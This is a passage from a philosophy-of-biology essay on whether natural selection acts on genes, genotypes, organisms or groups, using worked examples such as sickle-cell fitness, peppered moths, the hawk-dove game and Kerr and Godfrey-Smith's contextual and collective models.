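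This answers the objection from equilibrium. When the sickle allele has a frequency of one ninth, one allele copy in nine has a sickle partner, and in that environment the normal allele has a fitness advantage of 0.8. The other eight have a normal partner, and there the sickle allele has an advantage of 0.1. One ninth of 0.8 equals eight ninths of 0.1, so the two alleles have the same average fitness. A biologist who looks only at the averages will see no selection, but one who looks at each environment separately will see selection in opposite directions.

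The same goes for Sober and Lewontin's extreme case, in which both homozygotes die. When paired with a, allele A has a fitness of 1 and a has a fitness of 0, and when paired with A, these values are reversed. If a flood instead killed half the eggs at random, every contextual fitness would be 1/2 and neither allele would have an advantage in either context. At equilibrium, the two populations would have the same average allele fitnesses but different contextual ones.

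They also recover the differences in fitness between genotypes that the averages hid in the three-allele example, where A, B and C each had an average fitness of 1. When paired with A, the fitnesses of A, B and C are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When paired with B, they are 1.0, 1.3 and 0.7, and when paired with C, they are 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0. In the population without selection, all nine fitnesses are 1.

Contextual fitnesses can include information that the survival rates of genotypes leave out. Suppose meiotic drive puts A in 60 per cent of a heterozygote's sperm and eggs. If the heterozygote's fitness is 1.0, the expected copying success of A beside a is 1.2 and that of a beside A is 0.8. The organism's fitness is unchanged, but one of its alleles gains at the other's expense.

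Without drive, the two entries for the heterozygote must be equal, because its two alleles share a body and survive or die together. In the sickle-cell table both entries are 1.0, and a new drug that raised one to 1.1 would raise the other as well. The table records this equality but does not explain it. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, goes further and argues that the supposedly gene-level numbers are relabeled genotype fitnesses.

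### Dark moths in a mixed wood

Sober and Lewontin could accept this table and still deny that there is selection for the sickle allele, because the allele helps when paired with the normal allele and harms when paired with another sickle allele, which violates the uniform-effect requirement. Sterelny and Kitcher therefore attacked the requirement, using a textbook example of selection on organisms.

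In nineteenth-century Britain, soot blackened tree trunks near industrial towns and killed the pale lichens on them. Dark peppered moths became common there because birds found them less easily than pale ones. Biologists call this selection for dark colouring. But a polluted wood may contain patches that the soot did not reach, where dark moths are more conspicuous. Suppose nine tenths of the moths live among sooty trees, where 60 per cent of dark moths and 40 per cent of pale ones survive. The rest live in clean patches, where 30 per cent of dark moths and 60 per cent of pale ones survive. Overall, 57 per cent of dark moths and 42 per cent of pale ones survive. Dark colouring spreads, even though it lowers survival in the clean patches. If the requirement applies strictly to the whole wood, there is no selection for dark colouring there.

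A defender of the requirement could split the population into moths on sooty trees, where there is selection for dark colouring, and moths in clean patches, where there is selection against it. This restores uniformity, but perhaps not for long. The sooty part of the wood will have a few sheltered trunks, and the bark on a single trunk may be darker on one side. Some birds may hunt by movement and ignore colour. Each exception calls for another split, and Sterelny and Kitcher saw no guarantee that the splitting would stop before each subpopulation held a single moth. Selection needs variants that differ in success, so there would be no selection to describe within a subpopulation of one.

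The other option is to tolerate rare exceptions. This would handle the moth case, but it is hard to formulate a version that excludes the sickle allele. At equilibrium, eight ninths of sickle alleles sit beside a normal allele, where they help. A rule based on the majority of contexts would therefore imply selection for the sickle allele even when it is not spreading. The rule therefore has to reflect how large the effects are as well as how common they are. Average allelic fitness does this because it is an average weighted by frequency.

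Sober would reply that an average effect is different from a causal role in the population, as in his example of smoking that protects some people and harms others. That distinction may be sound, but it does not help with the moths. Dark colouring protects some moths and exposes others, yet Sober regards it as a clear case of selection for a trait. In *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem*, Glennan concludes that critics have effectively shown the requirement to be flawed. He traces it to *contextual unanimity*, the wider principle that a cause must work in the same direction in every background context. Many philosophers accept this principle, but Glennan rejects it too.

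So the moths are good evidence against the strict requirement, but weaker evidence that a partner allele is the same kind of thing as a tree trunk. The soot was there before the moths settled, and it stays the same however many of them are dark. But the sickle allele's partners are copies of the alleles whose success is in question, so Sterelny and Kitcher needed a case where the environment consists of competitors.

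### Hawks and doves

They found one in the *hawk-dove game*, a model of animals that compete in pairs for food or territory. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 units to fitness and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize or the injury, so each can expect −1. When two doves meet, each gets half the prize on average, or 1.

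| Opponent | Hawk's expected gain | Dove's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 0 |
| Dove | 2 | 1 |

It is better to be a hawk against doves and a dove against hawks. Mark Ridley uses the game in *Evolution and Theory of Games* (London Review of Books) to explain frequency-dependent fitness, since the advantage of being a hawk shrinks as hawks become more common. With these payoffs, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, where each has an expected gain of 0.5.

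The game has the same structure as heterozygote advantage. Being a hawk helps in one context and harms in the other, the contexts are other members of the population, and at equilibrium the average advantage is zero. But biologists readily speak of selection for hawkish behaviour when hawks are rare, and they do not usually conclude that the pair of opponents is the real unit of selection. Sterelny and Kitcher argued for treating the two cases alike, so that a partner allele counts as part of an allele's environment just as an opponent counts as part of an animal's.

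A defender of the uniform-effect requirement could divide the animals by opponent, so that in each subpopulation one behaviour is always better. Sterelny and Kitcher similarly divided alleles by partner, putting copies with a sickle partner in one population and copies with a normal partner in another, as in the sickle-cell table above. Being a normal allele has a uniformly good effect on copying in the first population and a uniformly bad one in the second. Genic selection can then meet Sober and Lewontin's own requirement.

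The division looks odd because it puts two genes of one organism in different populations. A heterozygote's normal allele has a sickle partner, so it belongs to the first population, while its sickle allele belongs to the second. No field biologist would call these populations, because they have no territories of their own and their members interbreed freely. If all of an organism's genes must belong to the same population, the division is illegitimate.

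However, insisting on that assumes that organisms are the things to sort, which is the point in dispute. The hawk-dove game has the same oddity. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk counts among the animals that faced doves and the dove among those that faced hawks. Nobody objects to splitting a single fight between two populations in this way, because the animals are separate individuals.

The analogy may be weakest here. A hawk that meets a dove gains 2 while the dove gains nothing, but the two alleles in a heterozygote ordinarily have identical prospects. Animals also leave a fight and go on to others, while partner alleles stay together for the organism's whole life. These differences give biologists good reason to regard the organism as a natural unit. But the uniform-effect requirement doesn't concern shared prospects or lasting partnerships, so Sober and Lewontin would have needed another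 principle to use them.

### What a "gene for" a trait is

An allele can count as a cause of its own spread only if it makes a difference to the bodies that carry it. Biologists talk of genes for dark colouring or malaria resistance, but Gould had objected that no single gene builds even a kneecap. Many genes contribute to any body part, and most genes contribute to many parts. He argued that if selection acts through whole traits, it cannot pick out the individual genes behind them.

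Sterelny and Kitcher replied that a "gene for" a trait need not build it. An allele is for a particular form of a trait if replacing a rival allele with it changes the trait to that form, given a standard genetic background and environment. The sickle allele is a gene for malaria resistance in this sense, because a person with one sickle allele and one normal allele is more resistant than a person with two normal alleles. Resistance also depends on the immune system, the spleen and thousands of other genes, but this does not matter because the comparison holds them constant.

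In Dawkins's example, if a mutation caused a specific difficulty in learning to read, the ordinary allele at that locus would be a gene for reading, because it would account for a difference between people who otherwise have what reading requires. No gene could produce reading from scratch, since reading takes eyes, a brain, language and usually a teacher.

On this account, an allele's role depends on which rival it is compared with, on the other genes, and on what counts as a standard environment. The sickle allele is an allele for malaria resistance when paired with a normal allele, and for anaemia when paired with another sickle allele. This fits well with contextual fitness, which also depends on the partner allele, but less well with the popular notion that a gene contains its trait in miniature.

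The definition makes talk of "genes for" traits defensible by requiring only that genes make a difference to those traits. Teachers also make a difference to reading, and mosquitoes to the survival of people with sickle alleles, so making a difference qualifies genes as causes but doesn't give them special status. Some philosophers try to base such a status on *causal specificity*, the degree to which many distinct changes in a cause produce many distinct changes in an effect. A radio's tuning dial has this kind of control, unlike its power switch. Farrell, in *Causal selection in context*, notes that philosophers have used specificity to explain why DNA matters for things close to it in the cell, but argues that the popularity of genetic explanations can be understood only by also considering effects far downstream. Survival and reproduction are among the furthest of these effects. Sterelny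 and Kitcher do not need genes to have special status as causes of survival and reproduction, as long as they claim only that alleles are causes among others.

### Brandon's argument that selection acts on phenotypes

An organism's *phenotype* is its observable traits, including its anatomy, chemistry and behaviour. Birds find moths by the colour of their wings, not by their DNA, so many biologists say that selection acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genes. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon (1982) tried to make this precise by separating the question of what the units of selection are from the question of the level at which selection acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the second question to Hull's interactors.

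Brandon borrowed the notion of *screening off* from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but its reading adds nothing to the forecast once the air pressure is known, so the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. The reading does not screen off the pressure, because a barometer may be broken, and then the pressure is still the better guide.

Let G be an organism's genotype, P its phenotype, and Oₙ the outcome that it leaves n offspring. Brandon's claim is that

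Pr(Oₙ | G & P) = Pr(Oₙ | P) ≠ Pr(Oₙ | G).

The left-hand side is the probability of n offspring given both genotype and phenotype. The equality means that once the phenotype is known, the genotype makes no further difference to this probability. The inequality means that the genotype alone is not as good a guide. Brandon concluded that in ordinary cases the phenotype screens off the genotype from reproductive success, and that selection therefore acts at the level of the organism's phenotype.

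Suppose that 60 per cent of dark moths and 40 per cent of pale ones in a sooty wood survive to breed, and that a cold spell during development makes one in ten moths with the genotype for dark colouring pale. A dark moth with that genotype has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, the same as any other dark moth. A moth known only to have the genotype has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 per cent. Brandon describes this by saying that the phenotype screens off the genotype.

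Sterelny and Kitcher reply that Brandon's comparison lets the allele's environment vary. Brandon keeps the wood and the birds the same but not the conditions of development, which for an allele are as much a part of the environment as the birds are. Among moths that develop at normal temperatures, all those with the genotype are dark, and their chance of survival is 60 per cent whether one conditions on the genotype, the phenotype or both. Since these probabilities are equal, neither the genotype nor the phenotype screens off the other. The gap between 58 and 60 per cent arose from mixing two environments of the allele.

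This weakens the argument, but part of it still holds. Two genotypes can produce the same phenotype in one environment. If dark colouring is dominant, moths with one or two copies of the allele look alike and have the same chance of escaping birds. With the environment fixed, their colour still explains their equal survival better than a list of their genotypes would. A defender of genic selection can respond that Oₙ counts offspring, not copies of alleles. A moth with two copies passes the allele to all its offspring and a moth with one copy passes it to half, so the genotype does affect the allele's success.

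Screening off is also not clearly a test of levels. A later link in a causal chain usually screens off an earlier one. The phenotype comes between the genotype and the offspring, and the number of times a moth mates comes between its colour and its offspring. If screening off revealed where selection acts, selection would act on mating, or on whatever event comes last before reproduction. In *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992), Sober, himself a critic of genic selection, criticized Brandon's claims that selection acts directly on phenotypes, that screening off characterizes the problem of levels, and that screening-off events explain better than the events they screen off. In *Discussion* (1997), a reply to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Brandon again defended explaining differences in reproductive success by phenotypes rather than genotypes.

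### One correct description or several

A biologist can treat a partner allele as part of a gene's environment or, equally well, as part of the organism. Sterelny and Kitcher did not think their argument made the organism-level description wrong. They distinguished two theses in Dawkins's writings. According to *monist genic selectionism*, every selection process has exactly one correct causal description, which is at the level of genes. According to *pluralist genic selectionism*, a process often has several equally adequate descriptions, always including one that treats properties of genes as causes.

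Sterelny and Kitcher rejected the monist thesis and defended the pluralist one. Brandon and the biologist Frederik Nijhout, who reject both, classify Williams's 1966 book and *The Selfish Gene* as monist and Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) as pluralist in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*. In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins compared the gene's and the organism's points of view to two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Boucher observes in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* (2020) that Dawkins called the two views "equally correct" but did not extend the same tolerance to groups and species. Dawkins considered selection among groups and species a different process and thought the evidence for it was poor.

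Sterelny and Kitcher were pluralists, but they still called themselves genic selectionists because the gene-level description is more general. An allele that biases meiosis in its own favour can spread while harming every organism that carries it, and a description in terms of what benefits organisms does not explain why. Genes can also affect bodies other than their own, as when a parasite's genes change its host's behaviour. The gene-level description can represent these cases in the same way as ordinary ones.

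Generality is a good reason to prefer one method of description, but it does not make the method's causal claims any truer where another method works equally well, and a pluralist should not want it to. The availability thesis is also a strong one, since a single selection process with no adequate gene-level description would refute it. Sterelny and Kitcher supported it mostly by redescribing the cases that critics had thought hardest. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith's later general formulas do more to establish that such redescriptions are always possible.

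### Real causes and useful fictions

Sterelny and Kitcher called their pluralism a kind of *instrumentalism*, the view that some terms in a theory are useful tools that do not refer to anything real. They wrote that there is "no privileged way to segment the causal chain" in a selection process, and that "targets of selection" do not exist. A target is the entity at the level where selection is supposed to act, such as the individual deer when predators catch the slow ones.

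This is hard to reconcile with their definition of pluralist genic selectionism, which treats the properties of genes as causes. If causal claims about selection are only useful tools, so are claims that genes are causes. Gould could then say that the pluralists had conceded his charge of bookkeeping and extended it to organisms.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if the instrumentalism applies only to targets of selection. If a doctor could replace one of the two sickle alleles in a fertilised egg with a normal allele, the egg's fitness would rise from 0.2 to 1.0. One biologist might attribute the rise to substituting a normal allele beside a sickle allele, and another to changing the genotype. Both would be right, and they would be describing the same intervention. They differ only in where they draw the line between the thing selected and its environment, and a pluralist can hold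 that there is no fact about where that line belongs.

On this reading, an allele's contextual fitness has a better claim to represent a cause than its average fitness does. The average effect of swapping alleles may not match the effect in any actual egg, whereas the contextual fitnesses give the gain or loss with each partner allele. This answers the charge that contextual fitnesses are mere bookkeeping. But it also makes genic selectionism more modest than its name suggests, because the causal facts no longer favour genes over genotypes.

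Claiming that targets of selection do not exist is a further step. Even if two descriptions of one intervention are both true, there may still be a fact about which entity selection acts on. A critic could say that it acts on the body, which ties the fates of partner alleles together. In *Pluralism, Antirealism and the Units of Selection* (1997), the philosopher Timothy Shanahan argued that the antirealist part of Sterelny and Kitcher's position has serious problems. He proposed Inclusive Hierarchical Monism, which he thought could keep the advantages of their approach without those problems. Boucher argues that one must choose between realism about the units of selection and pluralism about the models, but he does not say which.

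Kitcher and Sterelny later moved in different directions. Kitcher conceded that his 1993 book gave the philosopher Helen Longino good reason to regard him as a monist, but he saw the 1988 paper as in line with the broader pluralism he had come to defend. Sterelny, writing with Griffiths in *Sex and Death*, restricted pluralism to certain cases. In one such case, some beavers help to build dams and others shirk. Shirkers do better within each group, but everyone in a group of builders benefits from its dams. If builders tend to live with builders, they can have more offspring on average than shirkers do. Sterelny and Griffiths accept describing this either as selection among groups or as selection among individual beavers, with each beaver's neighbours counted as part of its environment.

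They make an exception for *superorganisms*, groups so tightly integrated that they function like a single organism. They think it is a matter of fact that such a group is a unit of selection. Boucher considers this mixture of fact and convention unstable. The exception also raises a problem for the 1988 argument, because few things are as tightly integrated as an ordinary organism. If integration can make a colony a real unit of selection, it seems that it should do the same for the body that two partner alleles share.

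## Waters on whether selection has one correct causal description

Sterelny and Kitcher treated genes as causes but denied that targets of selection exist, and these views are hard to reconcile. The philosopher Kenneth Waters, who had developed a similar pluralism in his doctoral dissertation in the mid-1980s, kept their pluralism without the denial. In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection* (1991), he argued that selection is a real force whose causes can have more than one correct description.

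Waters rejected two assumptions in the arguments about genic selection. One is that every selection process has only one correct list of the forces at work and the level at which each acts. The other is that a selective force must satisfy the *Pareto-style rule*, Sober's exact form of the uniform-effect requirement, under which a cause must help in at least one context and harm in none.

One can reject either assumption and keep the other. Sterelny and Kitcher showed that alleles can satisfy the rule if a biologist sorts them by partner, so someone who accepts the rule may still find that two descriptions satisfy it. One could also give up the rule, still think that selection acts at one level in each case, and look for another way to find that level. Waters had reason to attack both assumptions because Sober had used the rule to pick out the correct level.

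### Causes that sometimes have the opposite effect

Sober took his rule for genes from a general account of causation. According to *Sober's Use of Unanimity in the Units of Selection Problem*, a central thesis of his 1984 book is that a correct general account of causes in populations will also explain what it means to be a unit of selection. The account he chose comes from probabilistic theories of causation, in which a cause makes its effect more likely without guaranteeing it. If causes in general don't have to work in the same direction everywhere, Sober needs a separate reason to require this of genes.

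The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* describes an example that the philosopher John Dupré used in 1984 to attack the general principle. If smoking lowered the chance of lung cancer in carriers of a very rare gene, the principle would imply that smoking does not cause lung cancer, but nobody would stop saying that it does on learning of such a gene. Dupré suggested that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a *fair sample*, meaning one with the same mix of background conditions as the population. Ellery Eells defended the stricter principle in 1987, and Dupré defended both his objection and the fair-sample proposal in reply.

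On an *average-effect account* of this kind, C causes E if

Σ P(B) × P(E | C & B) > Σ P(B) × P(E | not-C & B),

where each sum runs over all the background contexts B. Both sides use the same weights P(B), so the formula compares two groups that differ in C but have the same mix of contexts.

The two accounts can disagree about a simple case. Suppose an allele D makes a moss hold more water than its rival d does. A leafy moss plant has a single set of chromosomes, so there is no partner allele to consider. The plants grow in three kinds of place, with these chances of surviving to reproduce:

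| Place | Share of plants | Survival with D | Survival with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ledge | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shaded bank | 35% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bog | 5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

D fails the Pareto-style rule because it harms the one plant in twenty that grows in a bog. It passes on the average-effect account because its average survival is 0.805, against 0.635 for d. If the bogs dried up and became shaded banks, D would pass on both accounts.

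Suppose the climate becomes wetter, so that 10 per cent of the plants are on ledges, 20 per cent on banks and 70 per cent in bogs. D's average falls to 0.51 and d's to 0.62, so D now counts as a cause of death. With shares of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, both averages are 0.65 and D has no average effect. The average-effect account implies a different conclusion about D for each of the three mixtures, although D's effect in each kind of place stays the same. Sober and Lewontin had complained about this feature of average allelic fitness. The Pareto-style rule implies the same conclusion for all three, but only by letting a few plants in bogs outweigh all the others.

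An average effect is still more than a correlation. Suppose another allele has no effect on survival but is common on ledges, where 90 per cent of plants survive, and rare in bogs, where 40 per cent do. If four fifths of its carriers grow on ledges and four fifths of the other plants grow in bogs, 80 per cent of the carriers will survive and only 50 per cent of the others. In a fair sample, carriers and non-carriers would be equally likely to grow on ledges, and the difference would disappear.

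Both accounts use only the table of survival rates and the share of plants in each kind of place. They differ over which summary of this information should be called a cause. So Waters's case against the Pareto-style rule removes an objection to calling alleles causes but does not show that they are causes. It also leaves a difficulty at the sickle-cell equilibrium, where the average effect of swapping one allele for the other is zero. There, a defender of genic selection has to look at each context separately, as Sterelny and Kitcher did with contextual allelic fitness.

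### What stays real

Waters accepted that a sickle allele paired with a normal one has the same fitness value as the heterozygote. But in a passage Lloyd quotes, he wrote that "the interpretations are not the same". The number can measure how well a single gene is likely to do in an environment that includes its partner, or how well a pair of genes is likely to do in the environment outside the pair, and both interpretations can be true of the same population.

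He applied the same reasoning to the t-allele in house mice, one of the best-known cases of selection among groups. The t-allele gets into well over 80 per cent of a heterozygous male's sperm, and males with two copies are sterile. Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that the allele was rarer in the wild than they expected from these two facts. House mice breed in small groups, and they worked out that females would often be in groups where every male had two t-alleles. Such groups die out, which removes their t-alleles from the population. Their model therefore has selection acting at three levels: the allele, the individual male and the breeding group.

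A gene-level account assigns the t-allele a fitness in each kind of environment. Suppose that an allele in a fertile mouse with fair transmission has a fitness of 1, and that heterozygous males put the t-allele into 80 per cent of their sperm. In a male, the t-allele then has a fitness of 1.6 beside a normal allele and 0 beside another t-allele. In a female, it has a fitness of 1 if her group has a fertile male and 0 if it has none. A biologist can weight these values by how often t-alleles occur in each environment to predict whether the allele will spread. Waters thought that this description was causally correct too. It describes several processes at the level of the gene, each in a different genetic environment, where others see one process at several levels.

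On Waters's view, it is a matter of fact whether sterile males cause groups to die out, and a gene-level account that ignored this would be wrong. An allele's fitness in each setting is also a matter of fact once a biologist has decided what counts as its environment. But there is no uniquely correct place to draw the boundary between the thing selected and its environment. Navigators face a similar choice when they describe a north-westerly wind as one force or as a northerly and a westerly component. They may choose the axes, but once they have, the strength of the wind along each axis is a matter of fact.

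An *instrumentalist* about selection would judge the models only by their usefulness. Suppose a harmless allele is inherited together with a beneficial neighbour. A model that assigns high fitness to the harmless allele will predict its spread for as long as the two stay together, and an instrumentalist who wants predictions has no reason to object. A tempered realist does object, because replacing that allele alone would not change any organism's survival.

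Sterelny and Kitcher would also have objected, because their instrumentalism applied mainly to targets of selection. Unlike them, Waters thinks of selection as a force that acts on a target, as Lloyd notes. But he has to let the target change with the chosen boundary. Otherwise "this process acts only on genes" and "this process also acts on groups" could not both be correct. He remains a realist about the forces by giving up the idea that a force's level is independent of how someone describes it.

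### The exchange with Sober

Sober replied to Sterelny and Kitcher in "The Poverty of Pluralism" (1990). Lloyd takes up one of his points, that none of the authors the pair had attacked thought selection acts only on organisms. These authors held a *hierarchical* view, on which selection can act on genes, organisms and groups, depending on the case.

A hierarchical theory undercuts the argument that gene-level descriptions are preferable because they are more general. It can also explain meiotic drive, as selection between genes within an organism, and it can treat other cases as selection between organisms or between groups, so the gene-level view is no longer the only one that covers all the cases. But this does not make any gene-level description false or less informative, and a pluralist does not need gene-level descriptions to be the best.

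Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters answered Sober in the same year, in "The Illusory Riches of Sober's Monism". They dismissed the search for the real unit of selection as "an exercise in muddled metaphysics" and advised philosophers and biologists to turn to more serious projects. They also held that someone can take the gene's point of view and still determine whether nature contains the kind of processes that biologists model as group selection.

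The last claim protects pluralism from the charge that it makes group selection a matter of taste, but it also weakens Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters's dismissal of the older debate. Biologists who asked whether group selection kept the t-allele rare usually wanted to know whether groups were dying out and whether the losses affected the allele's frequency. All three agreed that this was a factual question, so the biologists were not confused to ask it.

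### Lloyd on borrowed causes

Elisabeth Lloyd questions how a gene-level theorist finds out which environments to distinguish. Lewontin and Dunn discovered the effect of group extinction by studying mice at several levels, and Waters's account of the t-allele divides the allele's environment along the lines they had found. Lloyd argues that such accounts rename interactors, the entities on which selection acts directly, as parts of a gene's environment, and that the causal content of these accounts is therefore derived from the hierarchical model.

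According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifying an interactor at a given level requires a trait at that level whose relation to the success of genes or genotypes does not reduce to interactions at lower levels. It is not enough that genes are inside bodies and bodies are inside groups. Biologists disagree about the best statistical test for this. Waters suggested that a gene-level theorist could adapt a test that Lloyd had developed by changing what counts as the environment. Lloyd replies that this means taking a side in the debate that Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters had told everyone to abandon.

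Lloyd also questions why changing a model's variables should introduce a new cause. Scientists sometimes add variables to a model because they can measure a difference that the old variables do not capture, and they may then revise their view of the causes. The pluralists switch from genotypes to alleles without any new measurement. Lloyd suspects that they call the allele the cause only because their model assigns it a fitness.

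This criticism is fair if the pluralists claim to have found additional causes, but it is much weaker against the claim that the same causes can be described in another way. Replacing a sickle allele in a fertilised egg also changes the egg's genotype, and we can see this without a new measurement.

Lewontin gave Lloyd a more technical argument that allele frequencies and contextual fitnesses are not enough to predict evolution. Suppose the sickle allele has a frequency of 0.1. Under random mating, one sickle allele in ten has a sickle partner. With the fitnesses used earlier, the sickle allele's average fitness is 0.92 and the normal allele's is 0.91, so the sickle allele spreads slightly. Now suppose relatives mate so often that 55 per cent of sickle alleles have a sickle partner. The sickle allele's average fitness is then 0.56 and the normal allele's is 0.905, so the sickle allele declines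 steeply. The allele frequencies and contextual fitnesses are the same in both populations. To predict how each will evolve, a biologist must also know how often each allele occurs with each partner, which amounts to knowing the genotype frequencies.

The calculation shows that a gene-level theory is inadequate if it records only allele frequencies and contextual fitnesses. But a gene-level theorist can also record how often each allele has each partner, since this is a fact about alleles' environments. Lewontin thought a model restricted to genotypes was also inadequate, because working out the next generation requires information about how alleles separate into sperm and eggs. Lloyd concludes that biologists need several levels of description together, and presents this as a stronger pluralism than Waters's. This is a good argument against working at one level alone, but it gives no reason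 to regard the genotype's contribution as real and the allele's as derivative.

### Waters's reply in 2005

Waters answered in *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay* (2005), which returns to the sickle-cell example. He argued that the competing theories *parse* the same causes differently, dividing them in different ways between the thing selected and its environment, and do not disagree about whether there are high-level or low-level causes. In the genotype model, the pair of alleles is the thing selected, while in the gene-level model each allele is selected and the other allele is part of its environment.

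He also denied that a gene-level model becomes derivative by including facts about what happens outside the gene. Any model of selection has to include facts about the environment, and any theory may use facts about any level. A model of moths, for instance, needs facts about birds but is still a model of moths.

The paper also uses the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if a suitable intervention on the first would change the second. Waters applied this theory to Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait, and found that the distinction separates true causes from pseudocauses. Painting one of Sober's red marbles green would not stop it from passing through the round hole, so colour is a pseudocause. Replacing a normal allele with a sickle allele does change survival, by an amount that depends on the partner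 allele. Changing the genotype also changes survival, so both allele and genotype pass Woodward's test, and it gives no grounds for choosing between them.

Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005), in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, replied that this pluralism is too weak to be interesting. They accepted that parsing is more than a change of labels, because the gene-level model makes a causally relevant distinction between the two alleles and the genotype model does not. But both models contain the same information about causes. A stronger pluralism would need models that represent different causal interactions and still account equally well for the frequency of the sickle allele. For example, the two alleles in a heterozygote might differ in fitness, but in the sickle-cell case they do not.

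The two fitnesses do differ under meiotic drive, but drive also counts as selection between genes in a hierarchical theory, so it is not the example Waters would need. Lloyd and her colleagues seem right that parsing adds no causal facts, but Waters had not said that it did. By 2005, he was defending the view that a causal process can have more than one correct representation. Two models with the same causal information can support that view if neither way of dividing the information is privileged.

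Lloyd and her colleagues also appealed to history. Investigators of the sickle-cell gene worked with genotype models in 1923 and 1947, and the full explanation of the t-allele came from models that included sperm, organisms and groups. Gene-level theorists had translated such findings into gene-level terms but, according to Lloyd and colleagues, had never discovered a higher-level cause that hierarchical theorists had missed. Williams's appeal to parsimony had discouraged many biologists from looking for such causes.

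This is strong evidence about which approach has guided research better, and Waters accepted that practical considerations favour multilevel models, but it is weak evidence about which finished description is true. A biologist can move mice between groups and count the surviving t-alleles, and that experiment fits both theories equally well. Lloyd and her colleagues insist that questions about what exists can't be separated from questions about method. However, if gene-level models are translations, as they charge, it is difficult to call those models false, because an accurate translation of a true account is also true. Their paper describes the two kinds of model as "derivative from one another", and if each can be derived from the other, derivation cannot show which contains the real causes. Lloyd's objection does show that gene-level accounts depend on knowledge of bodies and groups,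 and that biologists who ignored higher levels would miss some of the causes.

### Wilson on entwined levels

Robert A. Wilson agrees with Waters that selection sometimes has no uniquely correct level, but for a different reason. In *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection* (2003), Wilson distinguishes *unit pluralism*, the view that nature contains several kinds of units of selection, from *model pluralism*, the view that different models are non-competing accounts of one process. Waters is a model pluralist, although Wilson argues mostly against biologists and philosophers who treat group and individual selection as interchangeable descriptions.

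These model pluralists often argue that if the same mathematics can express two accounts, the accounts cannot differ fundamentally. Wilson calls this a fallacy. Game theory can model the choices of people, companies and insect colonies, but that does not make people and insect colonies alike. A mathematical model represents only some features of a process and needs further assumptions to connect it with the world. Two accounts may therefore share an equation but differ on what groups do.

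For example, two groups may leave the same number of offspring, but one founds three groups of its own size while the other leaves a single group that grows too large to do well. A model that measures a group's success only by counting the individuals it produces will rate the two equally, though their descendants will fare differently. This is a defect, but a model pluralist can repair it by adding group size to each individual's environment, and Wilson admits to having no conclusive argument that such repairs must fail. The example shows only that some descriptions are less informative than they seem, not that they are false.

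Wilson proposes that levels of selection are often *entwined*, meaning that they regularly occur together and make no separate contributions to fitness. He imagines animals that live in nests, where unusually large individuals block holes to keep invaders out. These individuals need more food, so each nest does best with a certain proportion of them. They can grow large only because the nest is safe and its division of labour leaves others free to forage. Selection within a nest favours large individuals until they reach that proportion, while selection between nests favours groups that are hard to invade. Each process helps to maintain the other. Wilson compares them to two winds that have merged into a gale, and thinks it makes no sense to ask how much of the result is due to each.

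On this view, group-level and individual-level descriptions each divide up something that nature has not divided, so they are not two complete accounts from which a biologist may choose. Sickle-cell anaemia, which Wilson does not discuss, is a little like this. A person with two sickle alleles would be healthy if either one were normal, so there is no sensible way to say how much of the disease each allele causes. This is a problem for anyone who wants each allele to make its own fixed contribution, but less of one for Waters, whose gene-level account describes only what an allele does when paired with a given partner.

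Causes can also be distinguished when the credit cannot be divided between them. A rectangle's area cannot be split into a part due to its length and a part due to its width, but one can change either and see what happens. Similarly, an experimenter could plug the holes in some nests with stones, making them safe without any large residents, and see whether these nests left more descendants. Wilson anticipates this kind of experiment and objects that it changes the relationship it is meant to study. But on Woodward's theory, breaking an association is how one finds out which of two associated things matters. Entwinement gives good reason to doubt that each level has its own measurable share of the credit in an undisturbed population, but it does not show that gene-level descriptions are false. Wilson accepts that model pluralism has some appeal where levels are very tightly entwined.

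## Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation between gene-level and genotype-level models

Lloyd and her colleagues described gene-level and genotype-level models as "derivative from one another". Three years earlier, the biologist Kerr and the philosopher Godfrey-Smith had written out both derivations in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (2002). They mainly wanted to clarify the dispute over whether selection among groups of animals explains altruism, but their mathematics covers any population of small units that come together in larger ones, including alleles in organisms.

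### Two ways to count copies

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call the small units *particles*. Suppose particles come in two types, A and B. In every generation they form groups of size n, leave copies of themselves, and disperse. The number of copies a particle leaves depends on its own type and on how many members of its group are type A. A group could be n animals or, with n = 2, the pair of alleles in a fertilised egg.

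A *contextual* model gives fitnesses only to particles and treats the rest of the group as part of their environment. For a group that contains i particles of type A, it uses two numbers:

- αᵢ is the expected number of copies left by each A in the group.
- βᵢ is the expected number of copies left by each B in the group.

A *collective* model gives a fitness to the whole group and then records how the two types divide the output:

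- πᵢ is the total number of copies that the group leaves.
- φᵢ is the fraction of those copies that are of type A.

Adding up the members' copies converts a contextual model into a collective one:

πᵢ = iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ

φᵢ = iαᵢ / [iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ]

Dividing each type's share of the output equally among its members converts it back:

αᵢ = φᵢπᵢ / i

βᵢ = (1 − φᵢ)πᵢ / (n − i)

Groups with only one type need a separate rule because the fitness of the missing type is undefined. A group of n A's has an output of nαₙ, and the share of A is 1. A group of n B's has an output of nβ₀, and the share of A is 0.

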